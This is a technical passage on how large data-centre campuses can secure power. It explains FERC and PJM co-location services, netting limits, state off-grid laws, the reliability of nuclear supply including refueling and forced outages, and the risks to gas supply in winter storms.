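FERC also ordered PJM to clarify some quicker routes for new plants. For example, the owner of a new 800 MW plant that will export no more than 100 MW can request 100 MW of interconnection service. PJM then works out the grid upgrades needed for 100 MW, although it may still run safety studies at the plant's full output. A plant can also start on provisional service if the existing lines have room.

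FERC's *Order on Compliance and Directing Further Compliance* (2026), issued on April 16, dealt with PJM's first attempt to write these changes into its tariff. FERC accepted the clarifications for new plants but rejected PJM's definition of co-located load. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Further Compliance Filing in PJM Co-Location Proceedings* (2026), PJM had replaced "Point of Interconnection" with "Point of Change in Ownership". The difference looks trivial, but a developer has to agree with the transmission owner on where ownership changes. Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026), in *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*, explain FERC's concern that an owner could hold up a project by withholding that agreement. (They are lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher.)

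### What each service gives a campus

On June 18, 2026, FERC settled most of the terms of the new services in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*.

Network service, the traditional arrangement, gives a campus the right to draw its full demand at any time. PJM plans its lines for that demand, allows for growth, and buys generating capacity to cover it. But a campus cannot begin full network service until the transmission owners finish any upgrades it needs.

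While the campus waits for the upgrades, it can use interim network service. It can draw as much power as PJM decides the existing system can reliably deliver, and PJM can interrupt the service. PJM buys no generating capacity for the campus during this period. Once the upgrades are complete, the campus moves automatically to full network service.

Under Firm Contract Demand, the campus reserves a fixed number of megawatts. PJM plans lines and buys capacity for that amount only, and gives it the same protection from curtailment as network service. The campus must have equipment that prevents it from drawing more. A campus that expects to grow has to reserve its eventual demand at the start or make a new request for each increase.

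The minimum term is one year, but the customer has to give 42 months' notice to leave and cannot move any of the reserved amount to non-firm service for five years. FERC wanted to stop customers from dropping firm service whenever they expected capacity to become expensive.

Non-Firm Contract Demand lets a campus reserve grid power for periods from an hour to a month, when the lines have room. PJM doesn't plan lines or buy capacity for it, and curtails it before firm service. A campus that intends to draw nothing takes this service at 0 MW. A campus can also combine Firm and Non-Firm Contract Demand, for example by adding non-firm power when it needs more than its firm reservation. Neither service can be combined with network service.

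PJM had proposed much tighter limits. Every campus would have had to reserve enough service to cover its whole demand, with non-firm service for the part its plant normally supplied and firm service for the rest. The non-firm service would have been available only while the plant was offline. If the lines had no room for it, the campus would have had to buy firm service instead. FERC rejected the whole proposal because it would have forced campuses to pay for grid upgrades they had offered to do without.

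PJM objected that non-firm customers would threaten reliability by drawing large amounts of power over lines not designed to serve them, which would leave operators less room to deal with surprises. FERC called that speculative and said PJM could hold back more line capacity as a safety margin if it saw a risk. Nobody has yet operated the service in PJM, so neither side could point to experience.

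A campus may also have trouble getting these services even though PJM must offer them. FERC does not require utilities to take them on a campus's behalf. The transmission owners argued that a campus's ability to order service for itself would depend on whether its state lets customers choose their electricity supplier. In a state without that choice, a reluctant utility could leave a campus with only network service.

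### The 50 MW limit on netting

Many on-site gas plants fall under separate rules, called netting. FERC does not count a campus with an ordinary customer connection and its own generators as a co-located load, because the campus does not sit behind a power station's point of interconnection. PJM's old rules let the utility serving such a customer subtract the output of the on-site generators before PJM calculated its transmission charges.

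PJM designed those rules for customers such as a warehouse with solar panels. For a 1,000 MW campus with 800 MW of its own generation, the utility could have paid for as little as 200 MW at the hour of peak demand. But if the generators failed, PJM would have had to serve all 1,000 MW without having planned for it.

FERC has now limited netting to 50 MW at a single electrical location. PJM had proposed the same number but would have applied it to generator capacity, while FERC applies it to the load a customer nets. So a factory with 60 MW of generators, some of them spares, can still qualify if it nets only 40 MW. Existing users can keep the old rules for three years from the December order, and some until their current contracts end.

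In return, FERC extended the new services in June to large campuses with on-site generation, as long as they can limit how much power they take from the grid.

### A 1,000 MW campus with an 800 MW plant

Suppose a campus draws 1,000 MW, of which 800 MW comes from an adjacent plant and 200 MW from the grid. The table shows how much demand PJM plans for under each service and how much the campus must shed if the plant trips (stops suddenly). It ignores the campus's batteries and backup generators, and the reserves PJM buys above expected demand. A grid shortage here means PJM is curtailing non-firm customers but still serving firm ones.

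| Service | Lines planned for | Capacity bought | Load shed if the plant trips on a normal day | Load shed if it trips in a grid shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | None | None |
| Interim network service, with 1,000 MW granted | 1,000 MW, with upgrades unfinished | None | None | 1,000 MW |
| 200 MW firm | 200 MW | 200 MW | 800 MW | 800 MW |
| 200 MW firm plus 800 MW non-firm, already reserved | 200 MW | 200 MW | None | 800 MW |
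| 200 MW non-firm, already reserved | None | None | 800 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Non-firm at 0 MW | None | None | 800 MW, its entire load | 800 MW, its entire load |

With non-firm service at 0 MW, the campus cannot run above 800 MW unless it adds generation. Of these services, this one is closest to the original Susquehanna design.

The row with both firm and non-firm service is attractive only if the campus has its 800 MW reservation in place before the plant fails. The campus can easily arrange this for planned maintenance. To cover a sudden trip, it would have to hold and pay for the reservation all the time, assuming PJM had room to grant it. Otherwise it must shed 800 MW at once and then ask for non-firm power for the rest of the outage.

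A campus on interim network service is not allowed to draw on its plant during a curtailment if the plant has sold its capacity to PJM. The whole campus could then have to shut down beside a plant running at full output. PJM argued that it has first claim on the power from any plant that has sold it capacity. Enchanted Rock, which supplies on-site generators, answered that this was unfair to a campus that had paid for a new plant, because PJM would send the plant's power to other customers just when the campus needed it.

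FERC agreed with PJM but made an exception for plants that have no interconnection service yet, or only provisional service. With such a plant, the campus in the example would keep 800 MW during a curtailment and shed 200 MW. Whether the plant has a capacity obligation therefore matters as much as which service the campus has.

No one can yet say how often PJM will curtail customers on interim or non-firm service. It will cut their service before it calls on the businesses it pays to reduce demand ahead of an emergency. Two clean energy trade groups asked FERC to make PJM publish estimates of how often and for how long it would curtail these customers. FERC left the detailed triggers to PJM's manuals and individual agreements, but it ordered an annual report on the new services and suggested that the report include how often PJM curtails them. Until those reports exist, developers can only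 guess at the uptime of a campus on non-firm service.

### Making a campus keep to its limit

These services protect other customers only if the campus stops drawing power when it should. In the example with 200 MW of firm service, a failure of the protective equipment could suddenly add another 800 MW of demand that the grid was not planned to serve. PJM said it had seen such equipment fail. A former head of its transmission planning, testifying for Constellation, replied that the equipment has a full backup. He thought it too unlikely that both systems would fail just after the plant did to plan for it.

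FERC accepted that campuses could rely on this equipment, but it set heavy penalties for failures. After the first malfunction, PJM can suspend service for up to 120 days while it investigates. It terminates the service agreement after a second malfunction, or if the customer twice fails to follow an order to curtail or shed load. The customer can still apply for network service, but must wait for the necessary upgrades.

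FERC also introduced fines for drawing more than the reserved amount. A customer that exceeds its limit in any five-minute interval pays for that hour at twice the rate for firm contract service. Further penalties apply if it exceeds the limit again on the same day, or on other days, weeks or months.

PJM argued that fines alone would not deter violations, and the revenue figures support this. At the rental prices given earlier, a 1,000 MW campus brings in more than $1 million an hour, so its owner might prefer to pay a fine and keep running. Losing grid service for months is a much stronger deterrent. PJM wanted to go further and bar an offending customer from all the new services at all of its sites, but FERC thought that excessive.

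### Existing plants that stop selling capacity

When an existing plant contracts to supply a campus, PJM must study the change, and the plant's owner pays for any grid upgrades that result. The plant cannot start supplying the campus until the upgrades, protective equipment and meters are in service. If the campus takes anything other than network service, the plant must also give up its right to sell capacity to PJM for the part of its output that the campus will use.

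That last rule stops the owner from promising the same megawatts to both the campus and the grid. It doesn't replace the lost supply. If the 800 MW plant in the example already exists and the campus takes 200 MW of firm service, PJM loses 800 MW of capacity and has to buy another 200 MW for the campus, so it is 1,000 MW worse off. With network service, the plant keeps selling its capacity but PJM has 1,000 MW of new demand to cover, which leaves the same gap. If the plant is new, the gap is only 200 MW in both cases. (PJM credits plants with somewhat less than their full output, so the real numbers would differ a little.)

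Whether a campus adds to a regional shortage depends much more on whether its plant is new than on which firm service it chooses. Maryland's consumer advocate asked FERC how PJM would treat existing capacity that moved to data centers and who would pay to replace it. FERC said this was outside the scope of the case.

### When the services can start

PJM proposed to start all the new services on June 1, 2029, but was willing to accept applications earlier. It needed new software to curtail some customers and not others. It had also already fixed the demand forecast for its 2028–29 capacity auction, so 2029–30 was the first year for which it could buy capacity for firm contract customers.

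The developers' strongest reply was that PJM buys no capacity for interim or non-firm customers, so the auction calendar was no reason to delay those services. Vistra, a power company, added that a campus reserving 0 MW has no service to curtail and so does not need the software. Constellation pointed out that PJM wanted to start a different scheme for interruptible customers in July 2027. FERC was not persuaded that PJM needed three years, and ordered it to reconsider the date within 60 days and to say whether interim and non-firm service could start sooner.

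It would be unwise to rely on a project schedule that uses one of these services before June 2029 unless the developer can cite a FERC order approving an earlier date.

### When the shortage is of power plants

Network upgrades address a shortage of lines, but PJM is also short of power plants. Wilson and colleagues cite forecasts that PJM will add 2 to 3 GW of supply a year while data centers add 5 to 7 GW of demand. PJM and its independent market monitor have looked for ways to make new campuses wait for new generation or accept curtailment until it comes online. FERC has rejected most of their proposals.

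FERC's December 2025 order requires interim service to end when the network upgrades are complete. FERC refused to let it continue until a region had enough generation. The market monitor had separately asked FERC to declare that PJM could refuse service to large loads it could not supply reliably. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC rejected the complaint on March 23 because the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any law or rule without that power. The ruling was largely procedural, and FERC acknowledged that the complaint raised "very important issues", according to a summary by NYSRC (2026), New York's electric reliability council.

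On the same day as the June 2026 order on co-location, FERC issued show-cause orders to six grid operators: PJM and those serving California, New England, New York, the central states and the Great Plains. The Department of Energy had urged FERC the previous October to speed up connections for large loads. In the PJM order, FERC (2026) cited concerns that grid operators were not integrating these customers efficiently, and suggested defining a large load as 50 MW or more. The operators had 30 days to report whether they had enough generation for large loads, and 60 days to defend their tariffs or propose changes.

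PJM's own plan for addressing the generation problem would have put large loads without matching new generation on a curtailable service, called Interim Resource Adequacy Service, and set separate terms for those that brought new capacity. On October 9, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its plan for a registry of such loads, but rejected the rest, according to Troutman Energy Report. Howland reports that the curtailment plan would have intruded on state authority and might have discriminated between customers.

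As the rules stood in early December, a campus that wanted full network service in PJM might have to wait for new lines but not for new power plants. During a generation shortage, PJM can curtail a campus that has chosen interim or non-firm service, but it has no comparable power over a new campus with firm service, which ranks equally with existing customers.

The grid operators responded to the show-cause orders on November 16, and PJM proposed a combined one-year study. The results will probably differ by region, because FERC allows grid operators to choose different terms. The Southwest Power Pool, for example, offers a curtailable service for large loads under which it fines customers for exceeding their limits but does not suspend or terminate their service. A developer's experience in one region is therefore weak evidence of what it can get in another.

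### Texas and the state off-grid laws

Texas makes its own rules for most of its grid. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires customers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose whether they are making similar requests elsewhere in the state, which should discourage requests for projects that won't be built. Large customers that connect after 2025 must also be able to cut their demand when the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is ordering blackouts to protect the system. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell some of them to switch to their backup generators.

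The part of the law most relevant to co-location covers large customers that want to connect behind an existing power plant. ERCOT studies the effect on the grid, and the state utility commission then approves the arrangement, rejects it or attaches conditions. For instance, it can require the customer to reduce its demand at certain times so that the plant's power is available to everyone else. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead.

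Texas regulators weigh each deal with an existing plant individually, while PJM is to offer standard services to any customer that qualifies. The Texas approach lets the commission consider how much the grid needs a particular plant, but it also makes the conditions harder to predict, so anyone judging a Texas project should read the commission's order. The Freestone County approval is a useful example because the data center, at full load, would leave the grid only about 340 MW of the plant's output.

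An islanded campus avoids FERC's transmission rules but may still be subject to state utility law. In many states, a company that sells electricity to another company counts as a public utility, which can mean regulated prices and a duty to serve the public. Existing utilities may also have the exclusive right to sell power in the area. A campus owner can often avoid these restrictions by owning the generators too, but many developers want a specialist company to own the plant.

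Some states have loosened their rules on private power supply. In 2025, New Hampshire passed House Bill 672, which exempts suppliers that stay off the grid from most utility regulation. Utah's Senate Bill 132, passed the same year, lets customers with at least 100 MW of new demand buy from private generators under certain conditions. Neither law removes the need for an air permit or a fuel supply.

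An exemption that depends on staying off the grid is also a poor fit for the common plan to use on-site gas as bridge power. Once the campus connects, its supplier may lose the exemption, and the campus will need one of the services described above or its local equivalent. A developer planning this switch should be able to explain which rules will apply afterwards.

### Questions still open

PJM has not yet set the order in which it would curtail interim and non-firm customers, which a campus needs to know when choosing between the two services. In June, FERC told PJM to specify that order and to propose metering and data requirements that would let its operators see whether a campus was staying within its limit.

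FERC also put off deciding whether a campus that takes little or no power should pay an extra charge for relying on the grid. Commissioner Judy Chang supported the delay but said she was ready to act if costs shifted to other customers, according to Troutman Energy Report. Such a charge would make the 0 MW option less attractive.

PJM has also proposed a special purchase of new capacity, known as the reliability backstop, to address the generation shortage. In late September, FERC suspended the proposal for five months and opened a hearing on parts of it, including who should pay. Troutman Energy Report notes that FERC encouraged PJM to file a revised version instead of going through the hearing. The timing affects new campuses because FERC will not let PJM make them wait for new generation, which the purchase is meant to bring in.

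The courts could still change the co-location rules, since National Law Review notes that parties can seek judicial review of the June order. FERC has not yet acted outside the six regions that received show-cause orders. White & Case reports that FERC left a rulemaking open for areas without a regional grid operator, which include most of the Southeast and much of the West. A campus in those areas still depends on the terms it can get from the local utility.

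## Testing a nuclear supply

A service agreement sets how much grid power a campus may take when its own plant stops. If that plant is a reactor, it will stop regularly, because most American reactors shut down every 18 to 24 months to replace part of their fuel. Judging a nuclear project requires knowing how long these outages last, how often unplanned ones occur, and what powers the campus during them. It also matters whether the reactor can run without the grid, when it will start supplying power, where its fuel comes from, and what could shut down several reactors at once.

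### How often a reactor stops

Refueling outages averaged about 37.5 days across the industry in 2025, according to *Nuclear Power for Data Centers Playbook*, a draft guide from Idaho National Laboratory (Epiney, Poudel and colleagues, 2026). Constellation's reactors averaged 21.5 days. Operators schedule these outages for spring and autumn, when electricity demand is low, so a campus can arrange replacement power well ahead.

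However, the outages often overrun. *Fall 2025 recap* (Core Content, 2026), a post on a nuclear workers' forum, reports that the 22 refuelings of autumn 2025 averaged 36.4 days, against 29.4 in the original schedules. A campus that had reserved grid power only for the scheduled period would have been without it for the last week of an average outage. Output can also fall before an outage as the fuel runs down, which operators call coastdown. In September 2025 the NRC listed one Arkansas reactor at 90% power for this reason. The same reduction at a 1,000 MW unit would leave a campus 100 MW short.

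Forced outages are shorter on average but much harder to plan for. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (2024) counts 55 forced outages in 2023 and 39 in 2024 up to October 21. The longest in 2024 lasted 59 days, at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, after two transformers caught fire. A campus wired directly to a plant may depend on the plant's transformers, so it is worth asking whether the owner keeps a spare.

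The usual summary measure is the capacity factor, the energy a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Nuclear News' *U.S. nuclear capacity factors* puts the median American reactor at about 91% for 2022–2024. It averages over three years because a reactor's capacity factor can be misleadingly high in a year when it doesn't refuel. The best operators do better. T&D World's *Duke Energy's Nuclear Plants Record Capacity Factor of 96.9% in 2025* (2026) reports a company record. Reactors outside the United States do worse. The IAEA's *Energy Availability Factor Trend*, which uses a slightly different measure, gives a world average of 83.8% for 2024, so a developer in another country should not use the American figure.

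American reactors are also most dependable when the grid most needs them. Peterson (2026), in *Nuclear plants reported few outages in the first three weeks of January*, found that only 1.1 GW of nuclear capacity was out of service on January 6, 2026. Nearly three-quarters of that was Palisades, a closed Michigan plant that had not yet restarted. Excluding Palisades, only about 0.3 GW out of nearly 100 GW was offline.

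### One reactor or two

Suppose a 1,000 MW reactor feeds a 1,000 MW campus and stops for 30 days every 18 months to refuel. Refueling alone shuts it down for an average of 480 hours a year. With a second, identical reactor, the campus would be without nuclear power for only about 22 hours a year, provided the operator refuels the two in turn and each has a forced outage rate of 2%, meaning that it is broken down for 2% of the time it should be running. One reactor or the other is refueling for 960 hours a year, and the remaining one is broken down for 2% of that time, or about 19 hours. During the other 7,800 hours, both are broken down at once 0.04% of the time (2% of 2%), which adds about 3 hours.

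The 2% for forced outages is realistic. Epiney and colleagues list ten kinds of event that can stop a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States. Together these events happen about 1.1 times a year and shut the reactor down for a total of 168 hours, which is 2% of the time left after refueling. The 30 days for refueling is more doubtful, so the table includes other values, all with 168 hours of forced outages.

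| Refueling pattern | One reactor: hours refueling per year | One reactor: total hours away | Two reactors: hours with both away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days every 18 months (assumed above) | 480 | 648 | 22 |
| 37.5 days every 18 months (2025 industry average) | 600 | 768 | 27 |
| 37.5 days every 24 months | 450 | 618 | 21 |
| 21.5 days every 18 months (Constellation's 2025 average) | 344 | 512 | 17 |

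The second row is the best starting point for a typical plant. Its 768 hours imply the reactor is available 91% of the time, which matches the Nuclear News median. At the rental prices given earlier, one 37.5-day outage with no other supply would cost the campus about $1 billion in revenue, so nobody is likely to rely on a single reactor without backup.

Two reactors are still less reliable than the grid, which leaves a customer without power for about six hours in an average year. The 27 hours is also an average over many years. At 1.1 breakdowns a year, one reactor will fail during the other's refueling about once every six or seven years, and the resulting outage could last most of a week. Diesel generators can cover an outage that long only with repeated fuel deliveries and an air permit that allows it. *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute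 (EPRI), warns that running the generators for long periods outside an emergency could violate the permit.

The example makes two favorable assumptions. The first is that the campus can switch freely between reactors, which the terms PJM filed for Susquehanna did not allow automatically. The second is that the reactors fail independently, although two units on one site share a switchyard, a water source and the weather.

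Without the grid, a campus needs more and smaller reactors. Epiney and colleagues modeled the cheapest nuclear supply for a 1,000 MW campus. With grid backup, it is one 1,000 MW reactor, at $87 per megawatt-hour. If the plant can export power but the campus has no grid backup, it is three 500 MW reactors, at $95. If neither has a grid connection, it is 21 reactors of 50 MW, at $103. These prices use generic cost estimates and leave out batteries and power lines, so the trend is more reliable than the numbers. The trend is also uncertain, because the 21-reactor design works only if small reactors stop much less often than large ones do now. With today's availability, nearly two of the 21 would be off on an average day, and the design has only one spare.

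### Why the reactor still needs the grid

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and in most existing plants electric pumps must remove it. An NRC rule called General Design Criterion 17 therefore requires a plant to have on-site power sources and an outside supply, delivered over two physically independent circuits from the transmission network. The on-site diesel generators run only safety systems and produce a small percentage of the plant's output, so they can't power a campus.

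A reactor next door normally won't protect a campus from a regional blackout. When the grid fails, a large reactor loses its outside power supply and usually most of its load, and it normally shuts down. Epiney and colleagues report that a reactor loses outside power about once in 42 years, for 18 hours on average. This is rare, but the campus would lose its reactor and its grid supply at the same time.

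Less severe grid trouble can also cut a reactor's output. After Hurricane Helene damaged local power lines in September 2024, demand in parts of Georgia fell so far that the Hatch plant's operator took one reactor offline and ran the other at 80%, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. The plant had no significant damage. A large campus next door might have helped by using some of that power. EPRI notes that a big local load could prevent a shutdown in such a case, depending on the reactor's design.

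Some new reactor designs depend less on the grid for safety. One is the BWRX-300, a 300 MW reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, wants to build at Clinch River, Tennessee. The NRC's review explains that the applicant has proposed an alternative to Criterion 17 because the reactor does not rely on alternating-current power to handle the accidents in its safety case. But losing outside power may still damage a reactor that can stay safe without it. Reactors cooled by molten salt or liquid sodium need heating to keep the coolant liquid, and EPRI warns that the plant could be damaged beyond repair if the coolant solidified. A developer who proposes to run such a reactor without a grid connection should explain how the coolant would be kept liquid during a long shutdown.

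The grid also absorbs the difference between a reactor's steady output and a campus's changing demand. American reactors usually run at a fixed level, partly because fuel is a small share of their costs, so running at half power saves little money and loses half the sales. According to EPRI, varying the output also wears out components sooner, by repeatedly heating and cooling them, and uses fuel inefficiently. But French operators routinely vary their reactors' output, and the makers of many new designs promise that theirs can too.

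Suddenly losing the whole campus's load is a harder test. EPRI cites training material from Westinghouse, a reactor maker, in which a reactor shuts down after losing more than half its load. A 1,000 MW campus takes 79% of the output of a 1,260 MW reactor. If a fault in the data center disconnects the campus and the grid cannot take the power, the reactor can be out for days. EPRI's requirements call for newer water-cooled designs to survive a complete loss of load, so the developer should be able to say how much load the proposed reactor can lose without shutting down.

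### Four routes to nuclear power

A company can buy the output of existing reactors, pay for uprates, help restart a closed reactor or wait for new ones, and these options differ by years in how soon they can supply power.

| Route | Earliest realistic date | New supply | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing output | As soon as current contracts allow | None | Other customers lose the power; the license may expire |
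| Uprates | First of Constellation's due by 2028 | About 80 MW per reactor | NRC approval; work that overruns |
| Restarts | Crane due in 2027; Palisades had no firm date | About 600 to 835 MW each | Old equipment; few suitable plants |
| New small reactors | 2030s for most buyers | Up to about 350 MW each | Unproven designs; fuel; early breakdowns |

Buying power from an existing reactor carries the least technical risk, since the buyer can check the reactor's record. Google has also made such a deal in Finland. World Nuclear News reports that Google will buy up to half the output of the Loviisa plant, which will support the plant's operation until 2050.

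An uprate comes from better turbines, steam generators or control systems in a plant that already has a site, a license and a grid connection. The added power is modest. Constellation's uprates for Google average about 80 MW per reactor, so a 1,000 MW campus would need about a dozen to match its demand. Constellation expects to invest more than $4.3 billion in the Google uprates, or about $4.8 million per megawatt.

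Federal money may speed up the work. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026) describes a conditional commitment of up to that amount for Constellation's plants, not a final loan. Patel's *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan* (2026) reports that the money would support 1.1 GW of uprates across eight plants. Google and Amazon have agreed to support uprates with almost exactly the same total capacity. The two figures probably cover largely the same uprates, so adding them would probably count most of that capacity twice.

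Restarts bring back more power at once, but Palisades shows how uncertain the last steps are. The 805 MW plant closed in 2022, and its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in late August 2026. On September 21 Holtec announced a halt because a fuel assembly had tilted after workers placed it in the reactor. Engineers had to design and build a machine to retrieve it. The restart went ahead despite safety findings about the plant's work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*).

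In late October the energy secretary reportedly expected the plant to run before 2027, but EconoTimes' *Holtec Gives No Palisades Restart Date Despite Wright's Forecast* (2026) reports that Holtec gave no date. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that by November 30 the reactor had all its fuel but was still cold. Holtec still had to finish testing, heat the reactor, start the chain reaction, connect to the grid and raise power in stages.

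Constellation says its restart of the 835 MW Crane plant is ahead of schedule for 2027. By late September 2026, the NRC had finished its environmental review but was still considering an exemption request and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). These approvals would let the plant run until 2034. A 20-year power contract starting in 2027 would run 13 years past that date, so the buyer also depends on an extension to 2054 that Constellation says it will seek.

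Crane also needed rights to connect to the grid. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of these rights from a plant in Philadelphia. Few other closed reactors are intact enough to restart, so restarts cannot add much more nuclear capacity.

New small reactors are the least certain of the four. TVA was the first American utility to apply for a construction permit for one, in May 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *TVA Files First SMR Permit for GE Vernova Reactor* (2025). In April 2026, Epiney and colleagues expected advanced reactors to be widely available in five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. A campus opening in 2028 would need another supply for at least three years, and probably longer.

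The first units may also run poorly. Epiney and colleagues examined two reactors cooled by liquid sodium, the coolant TerraPower and Oklo plan to use. The American EBR-II typically ran at a capacity factor under 50% for its first decade, although its main purpose was research. Russia's BN-600 started at about 56% and took years to pass 75%. If a new design began at 56%, its owner would need nearly 1,800 MW of reactors to produce as much energy as a 1,000 MW campus uses. Planning such a project around the 91% capacity factor of today's fleet would be a serious mistake.

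### Where the fuel comes from

Nuclear power's strongest advantage over gas is that a plant keeps its fuel on site, typically enough for 18 to 24 months, according to EPRI. An on-site gas plant generally depends on continuous delivery. Frozen gas wells, broken pipelines and jumps in fuel prices do not stop a nuclear plant. If a nuclear fuel supplier fails, the operator usually has months to find another before the next refueling.

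Enrichment still makes fuel supply a risk over several years. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and most reactors need 3 to 5%. Russia has the world's largest enrichment industry and recently supplied about a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024 but allowed waivers until the start of 2028. Operators of existing plants can buy from American and European enrichers instead, though probably at a higher price.

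A bigger problem for many new designs is their fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5 and 20% uranium-235. The higher enrichment allows a smaller core or less frequent refueling. Russia was the only country selling HALEU commercially when the developers chose it. TerraPower announced in December 2022 that its first plant, in Wyoming, would be at least two years late because it would no longer use Russian fuel.

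American supply of HALEU remains small. Epiney and colleagues wrote that as of 2025 the country had no large commercial supplier and relied on the Department of Energy, which makes HALEU by diluting highly enriched uranium from its stockpile. Centrus, an enrichment company, had produced roughly 900 kilograms at a demonstration plant in Ohio by mid-2025, but a commercial reactor's first core can take several tonnes. World Nuclear News reported that Centrus signed a multi-year HALEU contract with the reactor developer Antares in September 2026. The contract shows demand, but Centrus still has to make the fuel. That same month, the engineering firm Bechtel left TerraPower's project.

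The BWRX-300, a small reactor, uses ordinary low-enriched fuel rather than high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), so its schedule depends mainly on licensing and construction. For a design that needs HALEU, a campus owner should ask for a signed contract covering the first core and at least one refueling, and for evidence that the enricher has the equipment to fulfill it.

### When several reactors stop together

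A safety finding at one reactor can lead to the shutdown of others that share its design. In late 2021 the French utility EDF found cracks in safety piping at its Civaux plant. It shut all four of its reactors of the same model as those at Civaux, then found similar cracks in a reactor of an older series. By mid-2022 EDF had about a dozen reactors out of service for inspection or repair. The IAEA's figure for world reactor availability fell from 82.3% in 2021 to 80.6% in 2022, and France probably accounts for most of the drop.

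In March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also ordered five reactors to shut because of an error in one engineering firm's earthquake calculations for their pipes. The five were not all the same type, so a check for common suppliers needs to cover more than the reactor's maker.

Shared faults can cause more downtime than all the coincidental outages in the two-reactor example. If a shared fault stopped both units for 60 days once in 30 years, it would add an average of 48 hours a year to the 27 hours when both are down by coincidence. A campus with 21 identical small reactors is well protected against one breaking down, but a design flaw could stop all 21. A grid with many kinds of power plant is much less exposed to this risk.

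An emergency at the plant could leave the campus without staff as well as power. Federal rules set a planning zone of about 10 miles around a large reactor, where authorities prepare to evacuate people or tell them to stay indoors. EPRI considers 5 miles or less a practical distance for a direct connection, so a campus wired to a large reactor would almost certainly lie inside the zone. Makers of new reactor designs hope for much smaller zones.

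In a serious emergency, the reactor would shut down and the campus would switch to batteries and diesel, perhaps just as its workers had to leave. Software engineers can move or pause a training run from elsewhere, but somebody on site has to refuel the generators. Such an emergency is unlikely, but a release of radioactive material could keep people away for a long time, even if the servers were undamaged. The campus owner should have a plan to save the work in progress and shut down remotely.

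A second reactor on the site may not provide backup power if the other has an accident. When Unit 2 at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, Unit 1, now the Crane plant, was undamaged but stayed closed until 1985.

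## Testing a gas supply

A gas plant normally keeps no fuel on site, so frozen wells or a broken compressor hundreds of miles away can stop all of its generators, including the spares. Anyone judging a gas project has to check both the generators and their gas supply, because a developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

### From the well to the turbine

Gas comes out of the well with water and heavier hydrocarbons mixed in. Small pipes carry it to a processing plant, which removes most of both. The gas then enters a high-pressure pipeline, where compressor stations, often 40 to 100 miles apart, keep it moving. The campus connects either to that pipeline or to a local gas distributor's network, which also supplies homes.

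In severe cold, water can freeze in the wellhead and block the flow of gas, which the industry calls a freeze-off. Icy roads can then keep repair crews away. Energy Central reports that this happened in December 2022. Some compressors and processing plants run on electricity, so a blackout can cut the gas supply and shut down more power plants. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* reports that, under a federal standard, grid operators must now prioritize power to critical gas facilities when they cut off customers to protect the grid.

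A pipeline holds a lot of gas under pressure, so losing one compressor does not stop deliveries at once. Instead, the pressure falls over some hours as customers take out more gas than arrives. This affects turbines first, because they need gas at much higher pressure than piston engines do. Many turbine plants have their own compressors to raise the pressure, so a project with spare turbines but no spare compressor is still vulnerable to a compressor failure.

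Which customers lose gas first depends on their transport contracts. A customer with firm transport pays a fixed monthly fee to reserve pipeline space, whether or not it uses it. A customer with interruptible transport pays only for the gas it moves, and the pipeline company cuts it off first when space runs short. According to Power Magazine, in every major cold spell since 2021 local distributors have cut off power plants without firm service to protect home heating. *Electric sector needs firm gas supply to protect grid reliability* (Wilden, 2026) covers a report prepared for the Natural Gas Council that urges power plants to buy firm supply. The council represents the industry that sells firm supply, but the cutoffs during past cold spells support the advice.

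Even a firm transport contract doesn't guarantee delivery. It reserves only space in the pipe, so the campus needs a separate contract for the gas itself. The pipeline company can also declare force majeure, which excuses it from delivering after an event beyond its control. And the service has to be firm along the whole route, because the campus can still lose its gas if the local distributor is allowed to interrupt the last few miles.

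Distributors have good reason to use that right. On the morning of December 24, 2022, pressure fell sharply in the system of ConEd, Manhattan's gas distributor. NRDC's *FERC Demands Gas Reliability Legislation following “Unprecedented” Gas Outages* reports that if the pressure had fallen much further, restoring service could have taken months. A distributor facing that risk is unlikely to keep supplying a data center.

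A campus that runs steadily has one advantage over an ordinary gas plant. During the January 2026 cold, according to PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), pipeline operators made customers take their gas at an even rate through the day. That rule hurts plants that follow changes in demand, but a campus that draws nearly constant power already takes gas that way. A campus that keeps its plant only as backup is in a much worse position. Gas for the weekend trades in advance, and PJM had to decide by 9 a.m. on a Friday which gas plants would run until the following Tuesday. If the grid failed on the Sunday, the campus would have to find gas while the market was closed and the pipelines were full.

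### What failed in three winter storms

The official inquiries into these storms come from FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid.

| Storm | Largest unplanned loss of generation | Demand that operators cut off | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 61,305 MW | 23,418 MW | Freezing at power plants, then gas supply |
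| Elliott, December 2022 | 90,500 MW | Over 5,400 MW in all | Mechanical or electrical faults 41%, freezing 31%, fuel 24% |
| Fern, January 2026 | 24,273 MW in PJM alone | No significant disruption | In PJM, mostly equipment |

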